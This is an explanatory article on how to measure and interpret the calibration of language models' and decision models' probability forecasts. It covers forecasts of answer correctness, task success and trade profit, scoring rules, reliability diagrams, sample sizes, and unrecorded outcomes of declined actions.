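# Calibration of language models' probabilities for their own decisions, and how to read a chance of success that never exceeds one half

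## What a model's stated probability refers to, and what calibration means

A language model can attach a probability to an answer or an action, such as a 70% chance that the answer is right or a 30% chance that a code change will pass its tests. The model may write the number in its reply (a written probability, "verbalised" in the research literature), or a program may read it from the model's output layer, which gives every possible next word or letter a probability (a token probability). A newer kind of system, the decision model, writes no text. The user lists options and the model returns a probability for each. The best known is TypeSafe's Jev, from September 2026. Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the outcomes to which it gives a 70% probability happen.

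Suppose someone asks a model about 100 possible trades. The model gives each one a chance of profit between 42% and 50% and recommends none of them. That could be sound advice or a fault in the model, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

The most useful missing fact is how many of the 100 trades would have made money. If the forecasts average 46%, about 46 profitable trades would fit them, while 20 or 75 would not. It would also help to know whether the trades given chances near 50% did better than those given chances near 42%. The wording of the question matters too, including whether profit was measured before or after fees, by what date, and against what alternative. So does the size of the gains and losses, since a 45% chance of winning $3 against a 55% chance of losing $1 is a good bet.

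A recorded probability may not come from the model, so its origin needs checking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent writes a confidence figure at every step of a task, and the software records 0.5 whenever the figure is missing or unreadable. A column of 50% forecasts from such a system might consist entirely of these default values.

The trades are invented, but a real study closely resembles them. In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, Zając and Dyrek (2026) gave Jev the week's headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. Jev's forecasts were between 0.45 and 0.54, while the index closed lower four weeks later for about 38% of weeks.

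### Three events that share the word "confidence"

A probability is always the probability of some event, but people who write about a model's "confidence" often don't say which event they mean. The event could be that the model's answer is correct, that its action succeeds, or that its action has a better result than the alternative.

Correctness of an answer is the oldest of these in research on language models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model put on "true", which they called P(True). They also measured P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before there is an answer to inspect. To get P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each training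 question, counted how many were right, and trained an extra output on the model to predict that. P(IK) therefore concerns the model's own ability rather than one particular answer, though they concede that it may just reflect how hard the question is for anyone.

An action is different because it may take dozens of steps and can fail at any of them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to P(IS), "the probability that I succeed", where success means something like fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. The estimate depends on when the model is asked, because before the work starts it has only the task description and the existing code, while afterwards it can look at the finished patch.

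Within a task, Hathidara also distinguishes the probability that a step is correct from the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. A long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear which steps are correct, whereas the final result can be clearly labeled a success or a failure. The two probabilities can also differ greatly. If a task needs 20 steps, each has a 97% chance of going right, and no mistake can be repaired, the attempt succeeds only about 54% of the time.

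Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to write small programs. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't; declining cost nothing. For each contract, the researchers asked separately for the model's chance of success and its decision to accept or decline. Asking for them separately is good practice because the decision depends on the stakes as well as the chance. With these stakes, accepting makes money on average when the chance of success is above one half, but different stakes would change that threshold.

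A model can also predict outcomes well but be bad at predicting which option is better. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. The researchers simulated 1,000 patients, half of them treated on average, and fitted two simple statistical models. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers knew how each would have fared both with and without treatment. The first model predicted the patients' outcomes better, accounting for 33% of the variation against 26% for the second. But it accounted for only 32% of the variation in the benefit from treatment, meaning the difference between a patient's two possible outcomes, while the second accounted for 95%. The first model used more of the patients' characteristics, but it didn't allow for the way one of them changed how much the treatment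 helped.

Nobody can run this check directly on real patients, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the benefit to a single person is never observable. Efthimiou and colleagues therefore define "calibration for benefit" and "discrimination for benefit" as properties to test separately from ordinary calibration and discrimination. Trades are easier to check, because a small investor who stays out can look up the price later and work out what the trade would have earned. When a software agent declines a task, there is no record of how it would have done unless someone runs the task anyway.

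### Where one half is a floor

In a question with two options, the probability of the preferred answer cannot be below 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half, and the preferred answer is the one with the larger probability. (With four options the same reasoning puts the floor at 0.25.)

The chance that an action succeeds can be below 50%. Suppose a model gives a trade a 44% chance of profit. The model's preferred answer to "will this trade make money?" is then "no", and the probability that this answer is correct is 56%. The trade still has a 44% chance of success if someone makes it. Neither number determines the chance that the trade beats an index fund over the same period.

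Read this way, the 100 forecasts between 42% and 50% look less odd, because they amount to the model answering "no" each time with a confidence between 50% and 58% (at exactly 50% it has no preference). Whether "no" should be the more likely answer every time depends on the trades, and sometimes a run of low numbers is right. Kaddour and colleagues tested three coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks, and the agents solved between 22% and 35% of them. Calibrated forecasts for the weakest agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, would have averaged 22%, but it gave an average of 77% when it reviewed the finished work. On those tasks, estimates that never exceeded 50% would have been a large improvement.

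This arithmetic holds only when the probabilities of the options add up to 1. They do for a decision model or a properly normalised set of token probabilities, but the probabilities a model writes out may not. For example, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models to rate each of four answers to a question in turn, and nothing in that procedure forces the four ratings to add up to 1. If a report gives a model's confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question as 0.45, the number may be the probability of "yes" when the answer was "no". The model may also have picked the option it rated lower, or written a number that is inconsistent with its others.

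### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that someone assigns to an event before knowing whether it happens. It must later be clear whether the event happened. The base rate is how often that kind of event happens overall. If 40 out of every 100 trades of some kind make money, the base rate of profit is 40%.

Calibration and discrimination both describe a whole set of forecasts. A single 70% forecast followed by a failure is no evidence of bad calibration, because about three in ten such cases should fail if the forecaster is calibrated. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the cases that succeed from the cases that fail. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better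 than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Two invented forecasters show that it is possible to have one of these properties and lack another. Both look at the same 100 trades, of which 40 make money. The flat forecaster knows only the base rate. The ranking forecaster is good at telling which trades are better but gives probabilities that are much too high.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of profit | Number of trades | Trades that made money |
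|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Ranking | 90% | 50 | 32 |
| Ranking | 60% | 50 | 8 |

The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated here, but its AUC is 0.5, so it doesn't help an investor choose between trades. The ranking forecaster has an AUC of 0.75 but very poor calibration. The trades it gave a 90% chance made money 64% of the time, and those it gave a 60% chance made money 16% of the time. An investor who buys whenever the stated chance is above one half would buy none of the 100 trades using the flat forecaster and all of them using the ranking forecaster.

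The ranking forecaster is nonetheless more useful than the flat one if someone has a record of past outcomes. Replacing its 90% with 64% and its 60% with 16% makes its forecasts calibrated, and they still distinguish the stronger trades from the weaker ones. The same investor would then buy 50 trades, of which 32 make money. Relabelling the flat forecaster's predictions cannot identify the stronger trades, because it gives every trade the same number.

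*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme version of the flat forecaster. A system that guesses at random on two-option questions and always states 50% gets a perfect score on the standard measure of calibration error. Sometimes no one can do better than a flat forecast. In the Nasdaq study, none of the models showed measurable skill at predicting the direction of the index. Zając and Dyrek observe that in that situation, a forecast only has to state the correct base rate to be calibrated.

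Two models with nearly equal discrimination can lead to very different decisions if one is badly calibrated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using data from 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk. Doctors traditionally selected patients for treatment at a predicted risk of 20%. At that threshold, choosing NICE Framingham for its higher AUC would mean selecting 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 under QRISK2-2011.

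A model that is calibrated in one setting may not be calibrated in another. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. So a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without a description of the kind of case used to check it.

The forecasts for the 100 trades range only from 42% to 50%. A model could still rank the trades well within that range, because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, but a model with no insight could produce the same range from noise.

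### History: the findings of 2022 and 2023

The field's early optimism came from work by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. There were substantial exceptions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 50%, an early example of forecasts stuck near one half. P(IK), when trained on trivia questions, was well calibrated on other trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

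These results came mainly from models that had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a subset of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the answer letters closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their own post-trained models, but largely corrected it by flattening all the probabilities by the same rule.

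Two months later, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to write down a probability with each answer. Because many vendors did not reveal token probabilities, they compared the written probability with how often the model repeated that answer over ten attempts. The written probabilities were usually better calibrated, often cutting the error by about half. On trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for several candidate answers before the probabilities often reduced the error further. On science questions, however, the first version of Claude had a higher error with a single written guess (0.265) than with repeated attempts (0.216).

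Later work has complicated all three findings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) links the damage from post-training to the method used. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that the text placed before an answer can determine whether written or token probabilities look better calibrated.

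## Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

To check a model's calibration, a tester needs to know the probability the model gave in each case and whether the event happened. Developers seldom publish such checks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds scores on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. Anyone who wants to act on a model's probabilities will probably have to run the check themselves, which they can do in a spreadsheet.

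### From a list of forecasts to a reliability diagram

The tester first writes down the event and its deadline, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "The trade makes money" is too vague, so the tester could instead write "Selling at the closing price on 30 June brings in more than the purchase cost, after fees." In their weekly question to Jev about the Nasdaq-100, Zając and Dyrek specified both closing dates and counted an unchanged index as not lower.

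The tester then saves every forecast, including those that led to no action, before anyone knows the outcome. Each is saved with the wording of the question and the version of the model. Choosing which forecasts to keep afterwards can make almost any model look good. Questions about past events are also risky because the model's training data may contain the answer.

At the deadline, each case gets a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't. A trade that is still open gets its 1 or 0 based on that day's price and stays on the list.

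*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the usual way to compare forecasts with outcomes. The tester sorts the forecasts into ten groups (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots one point per group on a reliability diagram, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal, give or take chance. The ranking forecaster from the previous section would have two points, at (0.90, 0.64) and (0.60, 0.16), both far below the diagonal.

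A point below the diagonal means that the event happened less often than the model predicted. If the event is "this answer is right", the model is overconfident. For other events, the word "overconfident" can mislead. If a model gives some trades a 20% chance of profit and only 10% of them make money, its chance of profit is too high, but it is underconfident that the trades will fail to make money, because it gives that an implied chance of 80% and it happens 90% of the time.

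*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) distinguishes over-prediction, where probabilities are too high across the whole range, from over-extremity, where they are too close to 0 and 1. The 100 trade forecasts between 42% and 50% could have the reverse of either error. The trades may succeed more often than forecast across the whole range, which would put every point above the diagonal. Or their true chances may run from 20% to 80% while the forecasts stay bunched together, which would make the points rise much more steeply than the diagonal.

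### Four scores and what each one misses

The formulas below cover N forecasts. Forecast i is the probability pᵢ, and its outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Group k holds nₖ forecasts with an average of pₖ, and the event happened in a fraction fₖ of them. The base rate over all N forecasts is f.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by group size:

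ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − fₖ|

For the ranking forecaster, the gaps are 0.26 and 0.44, so the ECE is 0.35. The ECE doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, or measure how well they separate good cases from bad ones.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a single score doesn't show which of them is weak.

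Log-loss uses logarithms instead of squares:

Log-loss = −(1 / N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The Brier score and log-loss are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. Roitman works through an event with a true chance of 70%. The expected Brier score is 0.210 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.250 for a forecast of either 0.9 or 0.5. The expected log-loss is 0.611 for 0.7, 0.764 for 0.9 and 0.693 for 0.5, so overstating the chance by 0.2 is worse than understating it by 0.2 on log-loss but not on the Brier score. The two scores differ more at the extremes. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log-loss of 4.6, and a forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite log-loss.

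The infinite penalty matters in practice because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, an open-weight decision model, on 2,000 short user requests in Portuguese and 2,000 in English. For each request, the models were asked which of five intents it expressed. About three quarters of Jev's answers put 1.00 on one option. In the half of the Portuguese requests that Brom used for reporting, 724 of Jev's 728 answers at 1.00 were right. That is excellent calibration if 1.00 means "at least 0.995". If 1.00 is taken literally, any one of the four errors makes the log-loss infinite, so a tester has to cap the probabilities before computing it and should state the cap.

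Confident errors may also explain why different scores can rank the same models differently. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 764 text questions. Jev had the better Brier score (0.197 against 0.233) but the worse log-loss (0.703 against 0.469).

Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. Brom and Wang and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the options, which is common when there are more than two. With two options, this sum is twice the score from the formula above, so always stating 50% scores 0.5.

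The formula for the AUC, with p⁺ as the forecast for a random success and p⁻ as the forecast for a random failure, is

AUC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can be high even when the stated probability of success rarely exceeds one half. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's answers to single yes/no questions had a high AUC, but that Jev often gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 when "yes" was the right answer. A program that acts only above 0.5 would miss those cases.

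The two forecasters from the previous section show how much the scores can differ. The last row is for the ranking forecaster with its relabelled probabilities.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| Ranking | 0.35 | 0.313 | 0.874 | 0.75 |
| Ranking, relabelled | 0 | 0.182 | 0.547 | 0.75 |

The ranking forecaster does worse on three of the four scores than a forecaster that repeats the same number for every trade, but relabelling the ranking forecaster's probabilities gives the best forecasts in the table.

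### Splitting the Brier score

A short piece of algebra separates the parts that the Brier score mixes. Suppose that all the forecasts in group k are the same number, pₖ. The error of one forecast is

pₖ − y = (pₖ − fₖ) + (fₖ − y)

Squaring this and averaging it over the group gives (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). The cross term vanishes because fₖ is the group's average outcome, so the differences fₖ − y add up to zero. The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the variance of outcomes that are 1 with frequency fₖ and 0 otherwise.

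The variance of all the outcomes together is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

f(1 − f) = Σₖ (nₖ / N) fₖ(1 − fₖ) + Σₖ (nₖ / N) (fₖ − f)²

Using this to replace the within-group variance gives

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N) (pₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N) (fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

or, in words, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the split to Murphy in 1973. The step from within-group to total variance is the law of total variance, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses for an even shorter derivation.

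Reliability is the calibration error, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the groups, and it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and it equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always states that base rate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this the score to beat. A model beats it only if its resolution exceeds its reliability. The ranking forecaster has a resolution of 0.058 and a reliability of 0.131, so it scores worse than the flat one.

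This comparison is demanding because nobody knows the base rate of a test period in advance. Zając and Dyrek used a fairer benchmark, the frequency among all outcomes known by the date of each forecast.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 trades a 45% chance of profit. If 45 make money, the Brier score is (45 × 0.55² + 55 × 0.45²) / 100 = 0.2475. Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55, also 0.2475, so the calibration error is zero. If 60 make money, the score is 0.2625. Uncertainty is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the remaining 0.0225 is the calibration error, the square of the gap between 0.45 and 0.60. Resolution is zero in both cases because all the trades are in one group, so the group's profit rate is the same as the overall rate.

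The Brier scores for perfect calibration and a 15-point error therefore differ by only 0.015. Someone who saw only the score of 0.2475 might also dismiss the model as little better than a coin flip, which scores 0.25, although no constant forecast could have scored lower on those outcomes.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) applied the split to language models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models answered 28% correctly. The sources were the model's written confidence, on a five-step scale from "certain" to "no idea"; a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state; and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

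| Source of confidence | ECE (ten groups) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Written confidence has the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues explain that it clusters near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated written confidence never went above 0.50. With a base rate of 28%, that ceiling isn't a fault in itself. The weakness is the low resolution, which is half that of agreement. (The parts in the table don't add up exactly to the Brier scores, because the forecasts within a group were not all identical.)

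Calibration can also improve while discrimination hardly changes. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices judged the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. Some of them practised with the probabilities of an underconfident neural network that was right 94% of the time. When they later worked without it, their reliability term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically distinguishable from the change in the other groups.

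### How many outcomes it takes

Even for a perfectly calibrated model, points will fall off the diagonal of a calibration plot by chance. If an event has true probability p, the share of n independent cases in which it occurs typically differs from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose a model states 0.48 and the true rate is 0.38, roughly the numbers in the Nasdaq-100 test. The gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

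n = 4 × 0.38 × 0.62 / 0.10² ≈ 94

Ninety-four outcomes is a bare minimum, because the observed share would itself vary and the test would miss the error about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the error requires about 190 outcomes, and halving the size of the error quadruples the number needed. Roitman's table, which he made for a different purpose with the same formula, gives 385 cases to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence and 9,604 to estimate it to within 1 point.

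These numbers apply to each group on the diagram separately. To tell whether trades given a 50% chance succeed more often than trades given 42%, a tester would need about 310 outcomes in each group, assuming the forecasts are exactly right. With 50 in each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, larger than the 8-point difference. So 100 outcomes are enough to detect a large overall bias in the trade forecasts, but not to tell whether the small differences between forecasts reflect real differences in the chance of success.

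The formula also assumes independent outcomes. The 88 weekly forecasts in the Nasdaq-100 test each looked four weeks ahead, so neighbouring forecasts covered mostly the same period. Zając and Dyrek therefore count them as about 22 independent outcomes. With 22, one standard error is as large as the 10-point gap. A hundred trades opened on the same morning may amount to even fewer independent outcomes, since one bad week for the market can make most of them lose money.

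Small groups inflate the ECE because it adds up the absolute sizes of the gaps, so gaps due to chance don't cancel. Dividing 100 forecasts near 50% from a perfectly calibrated model into ten groups of ten will produce an ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone.

Luck also affects cut-offs chosen from past outcomes. Brom tested the obvious method of finding the lowest confidence at which a sample of answers is, say, 99% right, and accepting everything above it. Where the target was hard enough to matter, accuracy over the whole set of cases fell short of it in 39% to 53% of trials. Methods that required a safety margin fell short in at most 3.7%. One of them, at its usual 95% level, needs at least 58 accepted answers to support a claim of 95% accuracy, even if all of them are right, and 298 to support a claim of 99%.

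### How a good average can mislead

The ECE depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed it for the same Laya forecasts under five grouping rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. The published forecasts and two corrected versions ranked in the same order under every rule, so the choice of rule affected the ECE values but not the ranking. Written probabilities are especially sensitive to grouping because they cluster on a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 groups. Most of the model's stated probabilities were at values such as 90, 95 and 100.

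Forecasts in a narrow range have the opposite problem, since nearly all of them may fall into one of the standard ten groups. For example, a model might give 50 trades a 42% chance of making money, of which 25 do, and another 50 a 48% chance, of which 20 do. The average forecast is 45% and 45 of the 100 trades make money, so the ECE is zero with a single group from 0.4 to 0.5. With one group per stated value, the ECE is 0.08 and the results show that the model ranked the trades backwards. Groups with equal numbers of forecasts, or one group for each distinct value, avoid this problem.

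The flat forecaster gets an ECE of zero by repeating the base rate. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which someone replaces a classifier's top probability on every case with its overall accuracy. The answers and accuracy stay the same and the ECE drops to zero, but the user can no longer tell which answers are doubtful.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when a tester pools different kinds of question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found that Jev's probabilities of "yes" were slightly too low on single yes/no questions and too high when it judged a long list of labels one at a time, such as 28 emotions of which only one or two usually apply. Pooled together, the probabilities could closely match the outcomes even though they didn't for either kind of question alone.

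Brom found a similar contrast between topics. After correction, one version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small sample sizes explain part of that difference, but probably not most of it. Brom also used English requests to set a cut-off meant to keep Jev's accepted answers at least 95% right, but accuracy reached that level in only 8 of 51 other locales. A tester should therefore break the results down by any category that matters for the decision, as far as the number of outcomes allows.

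### When "confidence" is not a probability

Some systems return a number called confidence that isn't the probability of anything. Brom compares three formulas for a question with k options. The simplest is the largest probability. Jev stretches this so that an even spread over the options gives 0 and certainty gives 1:

Jev's confidence = (k × largest probability − 1) / (k − 1)

Laya reports the largest probability as its "answer confidence". Its separate "confidence" field is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the options. This field is 0 for an even spread and 1 for certainty.

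With two options, all three formulas rank cases in the same order, but their values differ widely. If the preferred option has a 55% chance, Jev's formula gives 0.10 and the entropy formula gives less than 0.01. Jev confidences that never exceed 0.5 on yes/no questions would mean only that the preferred answer never had more than a 75% chance. Plotting those confidences on a reliability diagram would show a large calibration error that came entirely from the formula.

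With three or more options, a program can accept different answers depending on whether it measures confidence by the largest probability or by entropy. In Brom's example, one answer has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.59, 0.41 and 0. The first has the larger top probability, but the entropy formula gives it a score of 0.135 and the second 0.384, because one of the second answer's options has a probability of zero. A program that accepts entropy scores above 0.3 would take the second answer and reject the first, which no cut-off on the largest probability would do. A calibration check should use the probability of the option itself.

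### Outcomes that nobody records

Everything so far assumes that outcomes exist. Suppose a program trades only when the model gives a chance of profit above 50%, and the model never does. After a year there are 100 forecasts and no trades. The log would look the same whether the forecasts were right or 60 of the 100 trades would have made money. Forecasts that are too low can go unnoticed indefinitely, because no loss prompts anyone to investigate.

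Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. The paper also connects it to a much older problem in medicine, where doctors find out whether a patient has a disease only if they chose to run the test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the recorded outcomes can only extrapolate to cases that nobody ever accepts.

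A record that omits some cases can mislead more than having no record. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 cases and a model whose probabilities were exactly right. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model caught 75% of the positive cases. It appeared to catch 63% when hard cases were over-represented in the record, and 85% when easy ones were. If the chance of a case entering the record depended on the outcome, the calibration plot was wrong too. If an agent succeeds 45% of the time, as it predicts, but crashes in half of its failures before writing to the log, the log of 100 attempts will show 45 successes and about 27 failures, an apparent success rate of 62%.

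The remedy is to record what declined actions would have yielded. For a small trade, the program notes the price when the model declines, looks up the price at the deadline, subtracts the fees it would have paid, and marks the case 1 or 0 using the same definition of success as for a real trade. The method is less accurate for large orders because they would have moved the price.

Other outcomes exist only if someone acts, but acting in a random sample of cases makes it possible to estimate the rest. Corbin and colleagues simulated hospital software that advises doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. Cancelled tests produce no results, so hard cases were overrepresented in the record, and the model's AUC appeared up to 20% lower than its true value. They recovered the true AUC by randomly withholding the advice in a known share of cases, such as 5%, and counting each of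 those cases 20 times when computing the score.

The owner of a coding agent could do the same by running one in 20 of the tasks the agent declines, in a copy of the code where a failure does no harm. At that rate, collecting 94 outcomes would take nearly 1,900 declined tasks, so it makes sense to run a much larger share when trial runs use few resources.

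## Three ways to get a probability from a model, and how their calibration compares

A model's estimate of the chance that a trade will profit can come from the words it writes, from its output layer, or from a decision model. The three estimates can differ for the same trade, and the first two can differ even within a single reply.

### Asking the model to write the number

Getting a written probability takes only a prompt and a few lines of code. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, gave GPT-4o news articles about individual companies and asked whether each was good (A) or bad (B) for the share price in the short term. The prompt asked for the letter, a vertical bar, and a number from 0 ("not confident") to 1 ("very confident"), so a reply might be "A|0.7". A program saved the text after the bar.

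Chen and colleagues excluded the roughly 2% of replies with no readable number from their test of written confidence, which is safer than filling in 0.5. The number applies to the letter beside it, so "B|0.7" implies only a 30% chance that the news is good. The scale is ambiguous because a model guessing between two options could reasonably write 0.5, its chance of being right, or 0, which means "not confident" on this scale. It is simpler to ask for the probability of one named event, such as "this trade makes a profit after fees by 30 June", whatever the model recommends.

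The written numbers clustered strongly on round values here too. GPT-4o wrote exactly 0.8 more than 35% of the time and rarely used a second decimal, although the prompt didn't rule it out. An earlier draft, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza's *Out of the (Black)Box* (2025), found that GPT-4 wrote 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 in 85% of cases and that GPT-3.5 wrote 0.8 in 77%. This clustering makes cut-offs crude, because moving one from just below 0.8 to just above it would reject more than a third of GPT-4o's answers. The draft also found that describing the scale in the prompt as running from 1 to 0, instead of from 0 to 1, changed the written numbers a great deal but hardly changed the token probabilities.

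Chance also affects the written confidence, because a language model normally picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, and each pick affects the words that follow. To measure this, Chen and colleagues chose 500 articles on which GPT-4o was nearly undecided, with token probabilities for "A" between 0.4 and 0.6, and ran the prompt 100 times on each. For the same article, the written confidence averaged 0.034 higher when the model picked "A", which is about a third of the standard deviation of written confidence across all the articles. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias favours the letter A or good news, but swapping the letters would.

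When a model is undecided, the bigger problem is that its answer flips between runs. If one run returns "A|0.7" and the next "B|0.7", the implied chance of good news drops from 70% to 30% for the same article. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but takes more calls.

### Reading the output layer

A token probability avoids the random pick, because a program reads the probabilities before the model chooses a word. The usual procedure has four steps:

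1. Give the model the situation, the question and the options, each with a letter or number, and ask for the label alone.
2. Request the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
3. Add up the tokens that stand for the same option, such as "Yes" and "yes".
4. Divide each option's total by the sum over all the options.

Skipping the last step, the division, can by itself keep a whole column of probabilities under 50%. Suppose the output layer gives "yes" 0.44, "no" 0.36, and everything else, such as "It" or "Based", 0.20. Dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" gives "yes" a probability of 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. Without the division, the trade's recorded chance of success would be 44%, even though "yes" is more probable than "no".

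The sum before the division, here 0.80, is also worth saving. If it is small, most of the probability was on something other than an answer, and the split between "yes" and "no" may mean little. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) treats a sum above roughly 0.75 as high enough to interpret the split and a sum of 0.30 as too low.

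Single-letter labels only work for up to 26 options. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) instead put a number in square brackets before each option and start the model's reply with "Best answer: [". The program then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that complete each label. Each label includes the closing bracket, so the probability of option 1 doesn't include that of options 10 to 19. Li and Wagle used this method to choose among 77 kinds of banking request in one prompt.

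Token probabilities depend on how the options appear in the prompt. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) lists earlier research that found effects from the options' order, their wording, and which came last. Asking about each option separately removes the effect of order, but it also prevents the model from comparing the options, which some questions need, such as those with a "none of the above" option. On JevBench, a public set of 231 decision questions, Li and Wagle report 76.2% accuracy for a system that scores options separately and 81.4% for their own, which shows the same underlying model all the options at once. An easy precaution is to ask in both orders and average the results. If "profit" gets 0.62 when listed first and 0.48 when listed second, the average is 0.55, but the 14-point gap is a reason not to read much into the average being above one half.

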